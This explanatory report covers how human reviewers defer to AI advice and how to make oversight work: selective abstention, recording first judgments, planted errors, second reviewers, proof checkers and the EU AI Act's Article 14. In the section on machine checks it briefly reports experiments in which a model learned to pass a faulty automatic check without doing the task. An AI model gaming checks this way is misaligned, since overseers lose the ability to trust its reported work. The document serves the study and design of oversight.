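In this example, the lights do harm once the rating models share more than half of the errors. This is a realistic danger because different language models often make the same mistakes. Before relying on such ratings, a hospital would need to know how often a green light appears beside a wrong answer. It can't learn this from physicians' average accuracy on a fixed set of cases.

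### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Developers could have an AI withhold its answer when its confidence is low, so that reviewers can't defer to it. If DeepMind's fact-checker had withheld its verdicts on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, raters would not have seen 47% of its wrong verdicts or 10% of its correct ones (169 of 1,682). Whether withholding answers is worthwhile also depends on how people treat the advice they still get.

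In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Participants picked an option, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group on every decision. The other group saw only the message "No advice available" on two of the eight, and knew beforehand that the AI would advise selectively. Participants never learned which answers were right.

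The researchers then looked at the last two decisions, on which everyone received advice. They defined experts as the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who took the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who took the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among the others could be due to chance, but the two groups' responses differed significantly. The difference depended on how skilled people believed they were, since their actual accuracy did not predict how they responded.

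Selective advice seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing patience with the AI. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of constant advice fell from 56.7% early in the session to 41.4% later, while acceptance of selective advice rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Self-rated experts also found the selective AI less tiring, rating their mental effort at 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.6 for constant advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to this lower effort, but in their statistical model it explains only about 2.3 percentage points of a 15-point rise.

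The experiment has an important limitation as evidence about oversight, because the AI never gave bad advice. It withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions rather than when it was unsure. Each question also had two equally good options, so people who accepted a recommendation were often swapping one good answer for another. The results suggest that occasionally withholding advice can reduce under-reliance among people who think of themselves as experts, but they don't show whether it prevents harmful reversals.

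Withholding low-confidence verdicts could even make the remaining errors more dangerous. If self-rated experts accepted wrong advice at the rates in the table, and every wrong verdict from DeepMind's fact-checker contradicted them, they would accept about 90 of its 236 errors when it always gave a verdict. If it withheld its 280 least confident verdicts, they would accept about 67 of the remaining 125 errors. They would accept fewer errors in total, but would be more likely to accept each confident one. Reviewers also need to know that a missing verdict means low confidence, because they might stop looking if they took it to mean "no problem found".

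### Recording a first judgment

In judge-advisor experiments, researchers record a participant's first answer so that they can count reversals, and an employer could do the same in ordinary work. A hospital could log the radiologist's reading before she sees the software's, then compare it with her final report once the correct diagnosis is known. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that such a log can't show whether she relied on the AI when her first reading already agreed with it.

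Recording an answer doesn't stop a reviewer from changing it. The endoscopists in the Barrett's study had given readings without the AI in a separate round, yet they still dropped about three in ten of their correct readings when the AI contradicted them. The radiologists in Milan followed altered advice almost as often when they had committed to a reading first as when they hadn't. In Aubreville's pathology experiment, experts moved on average about halfway from their independent estimate to the AI's, whether that made the estimate better or worse.

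Strongly disagreeing with an AI at first doesn't reliably keep experts from being swayed by it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which people usually gave less weight to advice that was far from their first judgment. But it also cites a study in which clinicians moved toward an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first. Trainee teachers who judged before seeing a misleading recommendation were also right more often than those who saw it first. Requiring a first answer may help people who would otherwise accept the AI's answer without thinking, but do less for a radiologist who would study the scan anyway.

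Requiring a reviewer to give her own answer before she sees the AI's takes more time, because she has to do the whole task unaided. It may also increase under-reliance, since a person who has committed to an answer may defend it even when the AI is right. Asking her to rate her confidence in her first answer would help an employer detect this. If she mostly rejects correct advice on cases where she was unsure, she is probably defending answers she has little reason to keep.

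### Feedback and planted errors

Prompt feedback affects deference more than a record alone does, at least among lay people. In the Jones experiments, it led them to ignore a good AI's correct advice less often, but also to accept more of its rare mistakes.

Outside experiments, feedback often comes late or not at all. Wolczynski and colleagues note that physicians often never learn whether their diagnoses were right and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see the result of an investment. An employer could pay to find out the correct answer sooner for a random sample of cases, for example by having a panel of specialists examine further test results. The sample should include cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed, because otherwise it would miss errors that both made.

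Planted errors provide quicker feedback. An employer puts AI outputs it knows are wrong into a reviewer's ordinary work and counts how many she catches. Airports similarly use software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and check whether the screener notices. Researchers have used planted errors in many of the experiments on mammograms and code, but using them routinely to check people who oversee AI is still mostly a proposal.

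Planted errors provide a direct measure of a reviewer's catch rate and a way to estimate how many genuine errors get through. If a reviewer stops 40 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is 80%. If she stopped 120 genuine errors over the same period, the AI probably made about 150, and she missed about 30. These figures are rough because, with only 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. She may have missed as few as 15 genuine errors or as many as 60.

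The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as genuine ones. People who invent errors will tend to choose kinds they already know, while the AI may make mistakes that nobody has thought of. An employer could make the test more realistic by putting genuine AI errors that were discovered later back into the queue, but the test would still leave out errors that nobody ever noticed.

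Planting too many errors would make reviewers distrust good advice. In the earlier example, the software was right on 95% of scans and in 68% of its disagreements with the radiologist. If the hospital planted enough errors to lower the software's apparent accuracy to 90%, the same as hers, the software would be right in only half of their disagreements. She could then reasonably reject more of its advice, including correct advice. Planting only a few errors a month would reduce her trust less, but the hospital would need longer to measure how often she catches them.

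The hospital also has to make sure no planted error harms anyone. It could use old scans with known outcomes, or reveal each planted error as soon as the radiologist has signed her report. The second option gives her the prompt feedback that ordinary work seldom provides.

### A second reviewer for disagreements

When a reviewer and an AI disagree, a second person can decide between them. In the earlier example, sending the 140 disputed scans to a second, independent radiologist stopped 81% of the software's errors. That result depends on what the two radiologists see before they answer.

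| What goes to the second radiologist | Does she see the software's answer? | Software errors stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan where the first reading differed from the software's | No | 81% |
| Only scans where the first radiologist still disagreed after seeing its answer | No | 57% |
| Only scans where the first radiologist still disagreed after seeing its answer | Yes | 40% |

The lower figures assume that each radiologist gives up three in ten of her correct readings when she sees that the software disagrees. It is therefore best to send a scan for second review whenever the recorded first reading differs from the software's, even if the first radiologist has since changed her mind. Recording the first reading can then prevent a harmful reversal, not only document it. The second radiologist should also read the scan before she learns what the software or her colleague concluded.

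The software is right on 95 of the 140 disputed scans, and the second radiologist would still wrongly side with her colleague on nine or ten of those 95. By comparison, the first radiologist would reject all 95 correct answers by always holding firm. The main drawback is the extra reading, which hospitals may struggle to staff.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, 2026) describes how radiologists in the Swedish screening trial MASAI read each mammogram without the AI's marks and then looked again with them. The software also gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

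This arrangement found more cancers than standard screening and cut the reading workload by almost half, without increasing false alarms. Some of the additional cancers were at a very early stage and might never have caused harm, a concern Conti raises.

MASAI tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show how much the first reading or the second radiologist contributed. It also assigned second readers according to the software's score rather than to settle disagreements, so a cancer that the software rated as low risk had only one radiologist to find it, instead of the two in standard screening. A hospital that wants a second reviewer to catch the AI's misses would have to send her some of the examinations that the AI rates as low risk.

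### Checks that need no human verdict

For some questions, a computer can check an AI's answer, so no person has to follow the AI's argument or hold firm against it. For example, a proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It rejects a proof with a faulty step no matter how confidently or at what length the AI defends the conclusion. Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a precise description of what it should do.

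A person still has to make sure that the description is right. Suppose a program should sort a list of numbers, and the description requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the description must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. If an AI writes both the description and the program, the reviewer could defer to it on a wrong description, and the proof would then show only that the program meets that description.

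Proof checkers are already in use, but they reject correct answers for which nobody has supplied a complete formal proof. A team that accepted only checked work would have to do without those answers or send them to a human reviewer. Ordinary software tests take less effort but are weaker, because they cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. The experiments with deliberately flawed checkers showed that a model can also learn to pass a faulty automatic check without doing the task.

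Many of the judgments that overseers make have no formal description. No proof can settle whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer, although a biopsy can come close, and its result doesn't depend on who argued more persuasively. A proof also can't show whether the results of an experiment on one AI model are good evidence about another, a kind of question that Bowkis and colleagues expect to remain hard to judge. Machine checks are most useful for handling the checkable parts of a task, so that the reviewer has more time for the rest.

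### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Companies must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Knowing that AI can be wrong is a weak safeguard on its own. Wrong advice still lowered people's accuracy when DeepMind warned them about it, and it lowered the accuracy of physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch. It also doesn't mention having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, or planting errors to test whether they notice.

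Regulators could still ask for evidence that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well people oversee a particular system. For example, regulators could use a checklist to confirm that a hospital had trained its radiologists about automation bias, or an experiment with planted errors to see whether the radiologists stopped the software's mistakes and how much of its correct advice they rejected.

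The article requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Because both people start from the AI's match, the second adds little protection if the same resemblance tends to fool them both.

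None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on how companies should manage quality. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the law lists separately, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

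According to an announcement from the Council of the EU in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the EU can limit the AI Act's application where the law on a product already contains similar requirements for AI. A company that sells mammogram software might therefore not have to meet Article 14 until August 2028, and requirements in medical device law could replace some of those in Article 14.
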